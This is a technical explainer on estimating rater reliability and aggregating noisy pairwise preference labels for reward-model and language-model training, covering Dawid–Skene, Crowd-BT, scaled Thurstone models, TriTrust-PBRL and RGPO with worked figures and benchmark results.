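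Each rater multiplies the error by a factor that depends on their accuracy, which is 0.6 for an accuracy of 0.9, 0.8 for an accuracy of 0.8, and 0.98 for an accuracy of 0.6. One rater at 0.9 therefore lowers the error as much as 25 raters at 0.6. A rater who guesses has a factor of 1, so adding them doesn't lower the error. The formula describes how fast the error falls, but it overestimates the error for small groups. For three raters at 0.9 it gives 22%, while their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time.

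A majority vote achieves this rate only when all raters are equally accurate. In Gao and Zhou's case of a few perfect experts among many guessers, the majority vote's error rate approaches 50% as the crowd grows if the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the crowd's size. If the number of experts equals that square root, such as 10 experts among 100 raters, the majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time. Dawid–Skene's error still falls exponentially with the number of experts.

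The formula holds when the accuracies are known, but Gao and colleagues show that sufficiently good estimates give the same rate. Such estimates are easy to get when many raters judge every comparison. Gao and Zhou found that each estimated accuracy then has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/m) after m comparisons, the same as if the rater had been scored against an answer key. For a rater whose accuracy p is 0.8 and who has judged 400 comparisons, the standard error is about two percentage points.

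Preference datasets have few raters per comparison, which limits how accurate the combined labels can be. If four independent raters are each right 80% of the time and ties are settled at random, about 10% of the combined labels will be wrong, even when the raters' accuracies are known exactly. Collecting more comparisons would improve the estimates of those accuracies but wouldn't lower this error rate. Lowering it would require more raters per comparison or more accurate ones.

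### Raters with few labels

The three-rater formula divides by a correlation, so small sampling errors can change the estimate a lot. In the example above, raters 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, the observed rate could easily be 5 points higher or lower. At 67%, with the other two rates unchanged, the formula gives rater 1 an accuracy of 0.84 instead of 0.9. At 57%, it gives an accuracy above 1, which is impossible.

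Bonald and Combes found that if each rater judges a random share s of the comparisons, the number of comparisons needed to estimate reliability is proportional to 1/(s²a⁴), where a measures how informative the other raters are. The share is squared because we can only measure agreement between two raters on comparisons both have judged. Halving s therefore quadruples the number needed, and halving a multiplies it by sixteen.

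Raters overlap little in real preference data. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, which gives 62,766 pairs of labels. These are spread over 25,651 possible pairs among its 227 raters, so two raters share between two and three comparisons on average. That is too few to estimate anyone's accuracy from a single trio of raters. Estimates are possible only because the fit pools each rater's agreement with all the others, using about 550 label pairs for the average rater but very few for those who labelled little.

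One remedy is to leave such raters out. Before testing methods on real data, Bonald and Combes removed everyone with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise none of the algorithms consistently matched a majority vote. A prior is less wasteful. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, estimate a rater's accuracy as

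(C + α − 1) / (t + α + β − 2),

where C is the number of the rater's t answers that match the estimated labels. Here α − 1 and β − 1 are the numbers of imaginary right and wrong answers, as in the priors described earlier. If both are above zero, a few early answers can't push the estimate to 0 or 1.

Full confusion matrices need priors even more. In *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) collected 40 labels from each of 67 raters. Most tasks had more than a dozen classes, which left about three labels for each row of a rater's matrix, so they smoothed each matrix by mixing it with the average matrix. They also found that simulations gave over-optimistic results when raters' mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, because people confuse particular classes with each other.

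Pulling estimates of raters' reliability towards an average can also make them worse if no rater is close to that average. Paun and colleagues tested this on Phrase Detectives, a game in which players decide what phrases in a text refer to. Half of the 294 players gave 13 labels or fewer, while a handful of very good players supplied most of the labels. The hierarchical model, which assumes a single population of raters, labelled 89% of the items correctly, compared with 94% for ordinary Dawid–Skene with a fixed prior. Paun and colleagues suggest that a prior that allowed for two groups of players might have done better.

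### Correlated errors

The models assume conditional independence, under which only accuracy can make raters agree more often than chance. They therefore overestimate the accuracy of raters who make the same mistakes, whether because of a common habit, similar tastes or deliberate coordination.

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, every pair agrees 58% of the time. But if raters 2 and 3 both lean towards longer outputs, they could agree with each other 70% of the time while each still agrees with rater 1 58% of the time. The correlations are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.40, and the formula estimates the accuracy of raters 2 and 3 at 0.82 and that of rater 1 at 0.63. Their log-odds weights become 1.49 and 0.52, so raters 2 and 3 each count almost three times as much as rater 1, although all three are equally accurate. If raters 2 and 3 always gave the same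 answer, their estimated accuracy would be 1 and rater 1's vote would have no effect.

More comparisons reduce the noise from sparse data but not this error, so the model's uncertainty narrows around the wrong rater accuracies.

A fourth rater allows a partial check. Each rater then belongs to three trios, and if all the raters make independent mistakes, the three trios should give the same estimate of that rater's accuracy. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) tried this with four classifiers. The estimates from different trios matched when the correlations between errors were small and conflicted when they were large. In the example above, adding a fourth independent rater with accuracy 0.7 would expose the problem, because rater 1's estimated accuracy would be 0.63 in the trio with raters 2 and 3 and 0.70 in the other two.

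However, the check won't detect a bias that all four raters share equally. If they all favour longer outputs to the same degree, every correlation rises equally and the trios still match. We can't tell a shared mistake from a correct answer using the votes alone.

Raters' errors can also be correlated because some comparisons differ in kind from the rest. In an example that Gao and Zhou credit to Nihar Shah, half of the raters are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are rare. Dawid–Skene gives each rater a single accuracy, which mostly reflects the common items, so it gives the first group most of the weight even on the rare items, where that group is guessing. Gao and Zhou prove that, with substantial probability, Dawid–Skene gets at least an eighth of the rare items wrong however many raters there are.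 The error of a majority vote falls exponentially as raters are added, because the guesses tend to cancel out. A preference dataset with many essays and a few programming questions could have the same problem.

Some models allow raters' errors to be correlated. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) introduced one called EBCC (enhanced Bayesian classifier combination). It divides each latent label into several subtypes and lets each rater's error rates vary by subtype, so two raters can both be error-prone on the same subtype. EBCC had the highest mean accuracy in a comparison with established methods on 17 real datasets.

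### Comparisons with a majority vote

The theory does not establish how much these failures matter in practice, but researchers have tested the models on datasets where experts or other trusted sources supplied the right answers. The table gives the share of items each method labelled correctly. The figures from Zhang, Chen and their colleagues are for EM started from a majority vote.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Tested by |
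|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a word's meaning | 10 | 99% | 99% | Paun and colleagues |
| Ordering events in time | 10 | 94% | 94% | Paun and colleagues |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 10 | 90% | 92% | Paun and colleagues |
| Deciding what a phrase refers to | 7 | 88% | 94% | Paun and colleagues |
| Identifying birds | 39 | 76% | 89% | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| Assessing documents | 5 | 65% | 70% | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
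| Identifying dog breeds | 9 | 80% | 83% | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |
| Rating web search results | 6 | 73% | 84% | Zhang, Chen and colleagues |

Dawid–Skene never does worse than majority vote in this table, and its lead ranges from 0 to 13 points. It gains nothing on word meanings, where every rater was more than 95% accurate and there was little to correct. It can help even when each item has many labels, since the bird task had 39 per item and one of the largest gains. The models also gave better estimates of rater accuracy. On the text-implication task, the correlation between raters' estimated and true accuracies was 0.89 for Dawid–Skene, compared with 0.78 when Paun and colleagues scored raters by their agreement with the majority.

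Bonald and Combes got less favourable results on six datasets, including several of the same ones. No method clearly beat a majority vote except on the bird and web-search tasks. On the text-implication task, majority vote had an error rate of 10%, compared with 16% for EM from the moment-based start. Zhang, Chen and their colleagues had reported 7% for the same kind of method. They ran EM until it converged, whereas Bonald and Combes stopped after ten rounds, which may explain part of the gap. The advantage over a majority vote is small enough that details of the fitting can reverse it.

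*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) more recently compared majority vote with Li and Yu's weighted vote, which estimates an accuracy for each rater. On two datasets with 20 labels per item, both methods scored the same, 94.2% on one and 85.7% on the other. On four datasets with three to five labels per item, the weighted vote was ahead by between 1 and 9 points. Preference datasets are closer to the second group.

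Dawid–Skene's advantage over simpler voting can depend on the kind of errors raters make as well as the number. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of them adversarial, in which all raters missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.4% for both a majority vote and a vote weighted by a single reliability figure. In a version with no adversarial raters and no such bias, Dawid–Skene's lead over both fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The study attributes the wider lead to Dawid–Skene's separate error rates for each category.

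*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) cites three earlier benchmark studies that also found Dawid–Skene among the best methods. But dataset builders seldom use it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that 34% of the datasets it surveyed relied on majority voting, while only two publications used Dawid–Skene. One team tried a probabilistic method but reported better results from a simple majority vote.

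Purificato and colleagues also show that the earlier result, that majority vote is the best rule for equally accurate raters, depends on how common each label is. If every rater has the same error rate e, below one half, the result holds as long as each of the two labels is correct in more than a fraction e of cases. For example, if raters are wrong 30% of the time, each label must be correct in more than 30% of cases. Pairwise comparisons meet this condition when the two outputs appear in random order, because each position then holds the better output half the time.

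## How does the model change when the labels are pairwise comparisons?

Developers can apply Dawid–Skene directly to comparisons by treating each one as an item with two possible labels, "A is better" and "B is better". But the results of some comparisons help predict others. If raters prefer essay A to essay B and essay B to essay C, they will probably prefer A to C too, even if nobody has compared those two. Dawid–Skene can't use this information because it treats each comparison's latent label as unrelated to the others.

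The Dawid–Skene model can also rate careful raters as unreliable because their pairs are close. Suppose two teams of equally careful raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. One team judges pairs whose scores differ by 3, so each member picks the better output 95% of the time and any two members agree on 91% of pairs. The other team's pairs differ by only 0.4, so its members pick the better output 60% of the time and agree on 52% of pairs. The three-rater formula then gives accuracies of 0.95 and 0.60. The corresponding log-odds weights are 3 and 0.4, the same as the score differences. A developer who used these weights would therefore give less weight to the second team only because its pairs were harder to judge.

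Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, separate disagreement due to close pairs from disagreement due to rater quality. Models for comparisons account for close pairs by giving each item a score, as the Bradley–Terry model does, but they differ in how they include a rater's quality.

### The flip model

Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Crowd-BT, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013). Each rater k forms a preference as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, reports it with probability q_k, and reports the reverse otherwise:

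P_k(A preferred to B) = q_k σ(Δ) + (1 − q_k) σ(−Δ), where Δ = s_A − s_B is the difference between the items' scores.

A rater with q = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with q = 0.5 guesses, and one with q = 0 always reports the opposite of their preference. Since σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), the formula is the same as

P_k(A preferred to B) = ½ + (2q_k − 1)(σ(Δ) − ½).

The factor 2q − 1 is the quantity b from the three-rater formula. It shrinks every probability towards 50% by the same proportion.

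Crowd-BT resembles the one-coin model, but it draws each rater's preference on a pair separately, whereas raters in the one-coin model all respond to a single latent label. Two perfect raters therefore always agree in the one-coin model. In Crowd-BT, two raters with q = 1 agree on only 52% of pairs whose scores differ by 0.4, and these disagreements don't lower either rater's estimated reliability.

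Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which is the flip model with q fixed at 0.95 for everyone. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) estimate this chance separately for each rater in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*. Their model, BBQ, restricts q to values from 0.5 to 1, so it can ignore a rater's answers but can't reverse them when they are usually wrong.

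When an item has few comparisons, it may win them all, and raising its score then always improves the model's fit, so the score grows without limit. Crowd-BT prevents this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by a perfect rater.

Like the one-coin model, the flip model has only one number per rater, so it can't describe a rater who favours the output shown first. Bugakova and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT gives such raters a q near 0.5 and so learns nothing from them. Their model, factorBT, assumes that a rater sometimes judges the items and sometimes responds to irrelevant features such as position, and it estimates how strongly each feature sways each rater. It can therefore represent each rater's biases, roughly as the full confusion matrix does for ordinary labels.

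### The scaled model

The alternative is to multiply the score difference by a coefficient for each rater:

P_k(A preferred to B) = σ(α_k Δ).

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) derives the formula above from Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a person comparing two items perceives each one's true score plus random noise and picks whichever looks higher. The paper divides the noise by α_k, so a rater with a large coefficient perceives the scores with less noise. One common choice of noise distribution gives the formula above, while normally distributed noise replaces σ with the normal cumulative distribution function. A negative α_k describes a rater who ranks the items in reverse.

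GLAD, a 2009 model by Whitehill and colleagues for ordinary labels, has a similar form. It gives each rater an ability α and each item a positive easiness β, and the probability of a correct label is σ(αβ). Ability is zero for a rater who guesses and negative for one who is usually wrong. In the scaled model, the size of the score difference corresponds to easiness, and its sign corresponds to the latent label. GLAD estimates an item's easiness from the labels on that item alone, whereas the scaled model also uses other comparisons involving either output to estimate the scores.

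A very accurate rater can be less informative than a noisier one. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that how often a noisy rater picks the worse item shows how far apart the two items are. A rater with α = 0.5 picks the better item 62% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 82% when they differ by 3, while a rater with α = 50 picks it practically every time in both cases. A developer who needs to know how much better one output is, and can ask the same question repeatedly, therefore learns more from the noisier rater.

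### Easy pairs and close pairs

The table shows how often each kind of rater should pick the better output.

| Rater | Close pair (scores differ by 0.4) | Easy pair (by 3) | Very easy pair (by 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, α = 2 | 69% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Flip, q = 1, or scaled, α = 1 | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Flip, q = 0.8 | 56% | 77% | 80% |
| Scaled, α = 0.4 | 54% | 77% | 98% |
| Flip, q = 0.5, or scaled, α = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
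| Flip, q = 0, or scaled, α = −1 | 40% | 5% | 0% |

The two models are identical for a standard rater, a guesser and a perfectly reversed rater, and nearly the same on close pairs. They differ on very easy pairs. The flip-model rater with q = 0.8 still gets one in five of these wrong, like someone who clicks without reading. The scaled-model rater with α = 0.4 is less sensitive to differences but can still see an obvious one.

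The choice of model affects how much each rater's vote counts. In the scaled model, the log-odds weight of a vote is α times the size of the score difference, so a rater with α = 2 counts five times as much as one with α = 0.4 on every pair. In the flip model, the weight can't exceed log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.39 for q = 0.8. A vote from a rater with q = 0.8 counts about 60% as much as a perfect rater's on the close pair, but 14% as much on the very easy one.

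The choice between the flip and scaled models also affects how strongly a wrong label changes the scores. When the two scores are 3 apart, a wrong label normally produces a gradient of 0.95 on the score difference. The flip model with q = 0.8 reduces this to 0.12, and the scaled model with α = 0.4 reduces it to 0.31. For a very easy pair, the gradient is almost zero in the flip model, which treats the label as a slip, but rises to 0.39 in the scaled model, which doesn't allow for slips on obvious cases. The flip model therefore seems safer when raters are inattentive, and the scaled model more natural when they vary in expertise, though both are presumably true of real raters.

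Crowd-BT and the scaled model performed about equally well in simulations, even though Jin and colleagues generated the data from the scaled model. They simulated comparisons of 20 items by three accurate raters (α = 10) and six who were close to guessing (α = 0.25), each judging about 300 pairs. Treating all raters alike put 6% of item pairs in the wrong order, and both models reduced this to about 2%.

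*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when raters' abilities differ, the scaled model estimates the scores more precisely than a model that treats raters alike. The proof applies to large samples and assumes that raters follow the scaled model. With less data, the advantage can disappear. In one of Jin and colleagues' settings, where the two groups had coefficients of 2.5 and 1 and each rater judged about 76 pairs, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model did at least as well as either alternative.

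Aczel and colleagues tested the methods on real human ratings by repeatedly resampling the raters and checking whether each method still found the same best item. For image-compression models judged by unscreened raters, BBQ found it 61% of the time, Crowd-BT 32%, and a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that ignores differences between raters 24%. With screened raters, all three found it at least 97% of the time. On a large set of chatbot comparisons, Crowd-BT found it 83% of the time, against 97% for the model that ignores rater differences. They suggest that Crowd-BT performs poorly when raters give few comparisons each, fewer than 40 in the image study. BBQ also has different priors and a different fitting procedure, so the results don't show that its formula is better. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells such evaluations.

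### From a list of items to a reward function

Because comparisons share items, raters can be checked against each other even if they never judge the same pair. Suppose rater 1 prefers A to B 73% of the time and A to C 95% of the time. In the scaled model, these rates correspond to α₁(s_A − s_B) = 1 and α₁(s_A − s_C) = 3, so α₁(s_B − s_C) = 2. A rater as good as rater 1 would therefore prefer B to C 88% of the time. If rater 2, who has judged only B against C, prefers B 73% of the time, rater 2's coefficient is half of rater 1's.

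Preference data for language models seldom allow this because, as Sun and colleagues observed, each output typically appears in only one comparison. A reward model solves the problem by computing scores from the content of the outputs. Training it on one rater's comparisons also changes its scores for outputs that only other raters have seen, and those scores can be used to check the other raters.

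*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) combines Crowd-BT with a reward model in this way. Its method, Deep Crowd-BT, replaces each rater's fixed q with a separate reliability for each label. A small neural network estimates this reliability from three inputs: who gave the label, what other raters said about the same pair, and the probability the reward model currently assigns to each answer. Training begins by treating nearly all labels as correct, so that the reward model learns a rough approximation of the task, and then alternates between updating the reward model and the reliability network.

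Zhang and Kashima tested it on clips from four Atari games with 2,500 simulated raters. Each rater had a fixed chance of being right, 70% on average, and judged at most 20 pairs. Agents trained on the resulting rewards learned faster in all four games than agents trained with a majority vote or the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and they reached higher final scores in two.

Letting reliability estimates depend on the reward model's own predictions makes sense when labels are sparse, but it can make the model's early mistakes harder to fix, because a correct label that contradicts such a mistake can look unreliable. The estimate is also no longer a property of the rater, since the same person can be reliable on one comparison and unreliable on the next.

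### Learning a signed trust for each rater

TriTrust-PBRL, from Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, keeps one coefficient per rater and applies the scaled model to a learned reward. Raters compare clips of an agent's behaviour, and the reward model R gives each clip a total score. The loss is

L = −Σ_k Σ log σ(α_k D), where D = R(chosen) − R(rejected),

and the inner sum covers all comparisons by rater k. Hosseini and colleagues call α_k the rater's trust. Setting every trust to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

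Training adjusts the reward model and the trusts together. For each comparison, gradient descent moves the rater's trust in proportion to

(1 − σ(α_k D)) × D.

Trust rises when the rater chooses the clip that the reward model scores higher, and falls when they choose the other. The change is larger when the scores are further apart and when the choice is more surprising. For a rater with a trust of 1 and clips whose scores differ by 2, choosing the higher-scored clip raises trust by 0.24 units, and choosing the lower-scored one reduces it by 1.76. The average change is zero if the rater chooses the higher-scored clip 88% of the time, which is the rate that a trust of 1 predicts. If the rater guesses instead, their trust falls by an average of 0.76 units per comparison at first and drifts towards zero, where the average change is also zero. If a rater consistently picks the lower-scored clip,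 their trust becomes negative, and each of their labels then counts as a vote for the other clip.

In practice, training on this loss alone worked poorly, because the force of a label on the reward model is proportional to the rater's trust. Trusts start at 0.01, which leaves the reward model with almost nothing to learn from, and later they can grow without limit. Hosseini and colleagues therefore made three changes:

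- They squash each trust into the range from −1 to 1 and divide by the largest absolute value, so the most trusted rater always has a trust of 1 or −1. At the start every rater has a trust of 1.
- They multiply each rater's part of the reward model's loss by the size of the rater's trust. A rater at 0.3 then has about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the force of one at 1, for the same prediction error, so guessers lose their influence sooner. Reversed raters keep theirs, because only the size counts.
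- They update the reward model with the trusts held fixed and the trusts with the rewards held fixed, so this extra multiplier can't distort the trusts.

### What the comparisons can determine

The loss depends only on the products α_k D. Doubling all rewards and halving all trusts leaves these products unchanged, as does adding a constant to every reward. Hosseini and colleagues prove that only changes of this kind leave the products unchanged if two conditions hold. First, comparisons judged by raters with nonzero trust must link every clip to every other, directly or through a chain. Second, a chain must link all those raters, where each neighbouring pair has judged at least one comparison in common between clips with different rewards.

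The proof starts from two sets of rewards and trusts that predict the same choice probabilities. Their products must match on every comparison, so for each rater the second set's reward differences are a fixed multiple of the first set's. Two raters who share a comparison must have the same multiple, because the reward difference on it is the same for both. The chain of raters extends this to everyone, and adding up differences along the chain of clips extends it to all rewards. The two sets are therefore related by

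R′ = aR + b and α′_k = α_k/a.

Fixing the largest trust at 1 or −1 leaves a = 1 or a = −1 as the only options.

The requirement of shared comparisons is stricter than necessary. Rater 1 and rater 2 in the earlier example had no comparison in common, yet their answers determined the ratio of their coefficients. But the theorem does not cover the robot-control experiments below, in which no two raters judge the same pair and the raters are linked only by training the same network. Hosseini and colleagues say this link helps training but doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

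### When the whole reward is reversed

The case a = −1 is the mirrored solution again. Rewards R with trusts α predict the same choices as −R with −α. An agent trained on the wrong solution pursues the opposite of what people wanted, and the loss can't be used to detect the error because it is the same for both. The flip model has the same ambiguity, since negating R and replacing every q with 1 − q leaves its predictions unchanged.

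Jin and colleagues avoided it by starting every rater's coefficient at 1, assuming that most raters are trustworthy. With a reward model, the initial rewards also matter. Hosseini and colleagues start them all at zero, so the first update counts all raters equally. If reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, this update moves the reward model in the right direction, and the trusts then separate the two groups. If the rewards start out large and random, the trusts adjust to an arbitrary ranking before the raters have much effect on it.

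The test used artificial clips with a known true reward. Four simulated raters each labelled 256 pairs, and no two raters labelled the same pair. The table gives the share of 200 runs that succeeded, meaning that the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
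| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

When started from zero, the method gave three reliable raters an average trust of about 0.84 and a single adversary about −0.84. With three adversaries and one reliable rater, it reversed the reward every time and gave the reliable rater negative trust, because it follows the majority and has no other information about which side is right.

The results for the random start are harder to explain. If an arbitrary starting direction were the only problem, about half the runs should have come out right, so something else in the training must have favoured the reversed reward when most raters were reliable. The size of the initial rewards clearly matters. In a further test, every group in which reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones came out right at least 92% of the time when the typical initial reward difference between two clips was 0.5 or less,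 roughly what an ordinary neural network starts with. At 1.4 the success rate fell sharply.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, guessing and adversarial raters in a group of ten, with 100 runs each. Starting from zero, the reward pointed the right way in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries. Its direction was close to chance when the two groups were equal in size, and reversed when adversaries outnumbered reliable raters. Guessers made little difference, although many of them could make the result less clear when the other two groups were nearly equal. Two reliable raters among ten can therefore be enough if there is at most one adversary.

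In runs that started from zero, adding one weak or part-time adversary to three reliable raters never reversed the reward either. Weak adversaries received smaller negative trusts. A rater who reversed a random half of their labels ended with a trust near zero, which is correct because such labels carry no information. One who reversed a random quarter ended slightly above zero. The flip model describes this rater exactly, with q = 0.75, but TriTrust-PBRL can only represent them as having poor judgement.

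### Robot control

Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots with PEBBLE, an existing method that alternates between collecting comparisons, updating the reward model and improving the robot's behaviour. Errors can compound because the robot's behaviour determines which clips raters see next. In the main experiments, four simulated raters judged separate sets of pairs, and the researchers averaged each result over ten runs. They compared their method with PEBBLE using equal weights, and with RIME and MCP, which handle doubtful comparisons without considering who gave them.

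With one adversary among the four raters, robots trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, while robots trained on the true reward succeeded every time. RIME reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and RIME, the best alternative, scored at most 570. All the gaps were smaller when the fourth rater guessed instead of always answering wrongly. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for a rater who is always wrong, so the adversarial tests suit TriTrust-PBRL.

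An adversary can be more useful than a guesser, because the method can reverse the adversary's labels. In a walking task with two reliable raters and three guessers, the score with 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one guesser with an adversary raised it to 533. Across four such replacements, the score rose by an average of 98 points and improved in three cases, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each score came from only five runs.

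The researchers also ran the flip model with the same reward network on the walking task, with two reliable raters, two guessers and one adversary. It learned more slowly than TriTrust-PBRL, levelled off at about 850 rather than 950, and fell to roughly 700 near the end. The simulated raters had coefficients of 1, 0 and −1, the values at which the two models make the same predictions. The difference must therefore come from how the two models train, and isn't evidence that the scaled model describes raters better.

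Hosseini and colleagues used only simulated raters in their experiments. Each rater answers according to a single true reward, apart from noise or deliberate reversal, and the main robot tests always include three reliable raters out of four. The results show that the method can recover a reward from raters who behave as its formula assumes, but not how often real people with negative estimated trust would actually be answering backwards.

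## How are the estimates used in training, and do they help?

Developers can use reliability estimates in three ways when they train a language model from comparisons. They can replace the votes on each comparison with the label that Dawid–Skene infers, then train as usual. They can weight each comparison's loss so that doubtful comparisons affect the model less. Or they can estimate reliability during training, using the model's predictions to judge the labels.

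Crowd-PrefRL replaces the raters' votes on each comparison with a single estimated label, which requires no change to the training method. But this discards how certain the estimate is, so a comparison with a 51% chance of favouring A becomes the same training example as one with a 99% chance. Weighting the loss can restore some of that information. Hosseini and colleagues cite RAPL, a 2025 method that weights reward-model training by the estimated reliability of individual judgements.

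Running Dawid–Skene before training requires several raters on each comparison. Estimating reliability during training doesn't, because each label can be checked against the reward model's prediction. TriTrust-PBRL and Deep Crowd-BT use this approach for simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. The approach would suit most preference datasets, which have one label per comparison.

### RGPO: inferred labels and weighted losses

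Huang and colleagues combine inferred labels with weights on the loss in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It has six steps:

1. Convert every rater's answer to A, tie or B.
2. Fit Dawid–Skene by EM with these three labels, which gives each rater a confusion matrix with three rows and three columns.
3. Give each comparison its most probable label, and drop it if that label is a tie, because DPO needs a winner.
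4. Reduce each rater's matrix to one reliability estimate, the average of its diagonal: q = (θ(A, A) + θ(tie, tie) + θ(B, B))/3.
5. Take the raters who chose A or B on a comparison and add up the reliability on each side. Let P be the share on A's side. The consistency of the vote is s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 1 if the raters are unanimous and 0 if the two sides are equal.
6. Multiply the comparison's DPO loss by ½(1 + tanh(s/λ)), where λ is a constant that Huang and colleagues set to 1.

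The inferred labels use the full confusion matrices, but the weights depend on q, which is a poor guide to how much a vote should count. A rater who always recognizes the better output but never says "tie" has two ones and a zero on the diagonal, so q = 2/3. That is close to the MultiPref mean of 0.646, even though this rater makes no errors on the strict preferences that DPO trains on.

A rater who ignores the outputs has a confusion matrix with three identical rows. The diagonal then adds up to 1, so q is 1/3 whatever the rater's habits. Log-odds weights would give this rater no influence, but RGPO's weights give the rater half as much influence as the perfect rater.

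The earlier rater who overuses ties has q = 0.43. A rater who never says "tie" and is right 80% of the time on strict preferences has q = 0.53, even though both raters' votes for A or B deserve the same weight.

Other single-number weights can fail more completely. In the simulations in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, a rater's weight rises by a fixed step, up to a cap, each time the rater agrees with the consensus. Mediocre raters also agree with the consensus more than half the time, so they reach the cap too, and their median weight equaled the experts'. Dawid–Skene was 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than this weighted vote.

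### How much the weights vary

With λ = 1, RGPO's loss weights can only range from 0.5 to ½(1 + tanh 1) ≈ 0.88. If all raters are equally reliable, the weights are:

| Vote | Weight on the loss |
|---|---|
| 5–0 or 4–0 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.64 |
| 3–1 | 0.59 |
| 3–2 | 0.51 |
| 2–2 | 0.50 |

Despite Huang and colleagues' objection to treating the two alike, a 3–2 vote still gets 58% as much weight as a 5–0 vote.

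The weights depend much more on how one-sided the vote is than on the raters' estimated reliability. Most reliability estimates on MultiPref lie between 0.5 and 0.8. In a 3–1 vote, the weight is 0.66 if the three raters in the majority have q = 0.8 and the dissenter has q = 0.5, and 0.53 if these values are swapped. In a unanimous vote, reliability has no effect. Four raters who guess but happen to agree produce a weight of 0.88, as long as the inferred label isn't a tie, and a single vote for A alongside three ties produces the same weight.

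The consistency score also does not depend on which answer the inferred label favors. In the earlier example, one rater with accuracy 0.9 votes for A and outweighs two with accuracy 0.6 who vote for B, and the loss weight would be 0.51. If a third rater with accuracy 0.6 also votes for B, the probability of A falls from 80% to 73%, but the weight rises to 0.54 because the vote is more one-sided. The probability of the inferred label, which the fitted model already provides, is a better measure of confidence, but RGPO uses it only to pick the label.

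### RGPO's results

Huang and colleagues trained two open language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref and the HelpSteer2 disagreement set. They added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO drops the reference model and scores an output by its average log-probability per token, while IPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared error. The versions without RGPO used labels that gave all raters equal weight.

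Language models judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison with 500 harder prompts and a different GPT-4 model. The table gives win rates in percent, first without RGPO and then with it.

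| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
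| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

With AlpacaEval's raw win rates included, RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores and lowered four. The other two drops were in Qwen's raw win rates on HelpSteer2 with DPO and IPO, each by about half a point. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant. They used one random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

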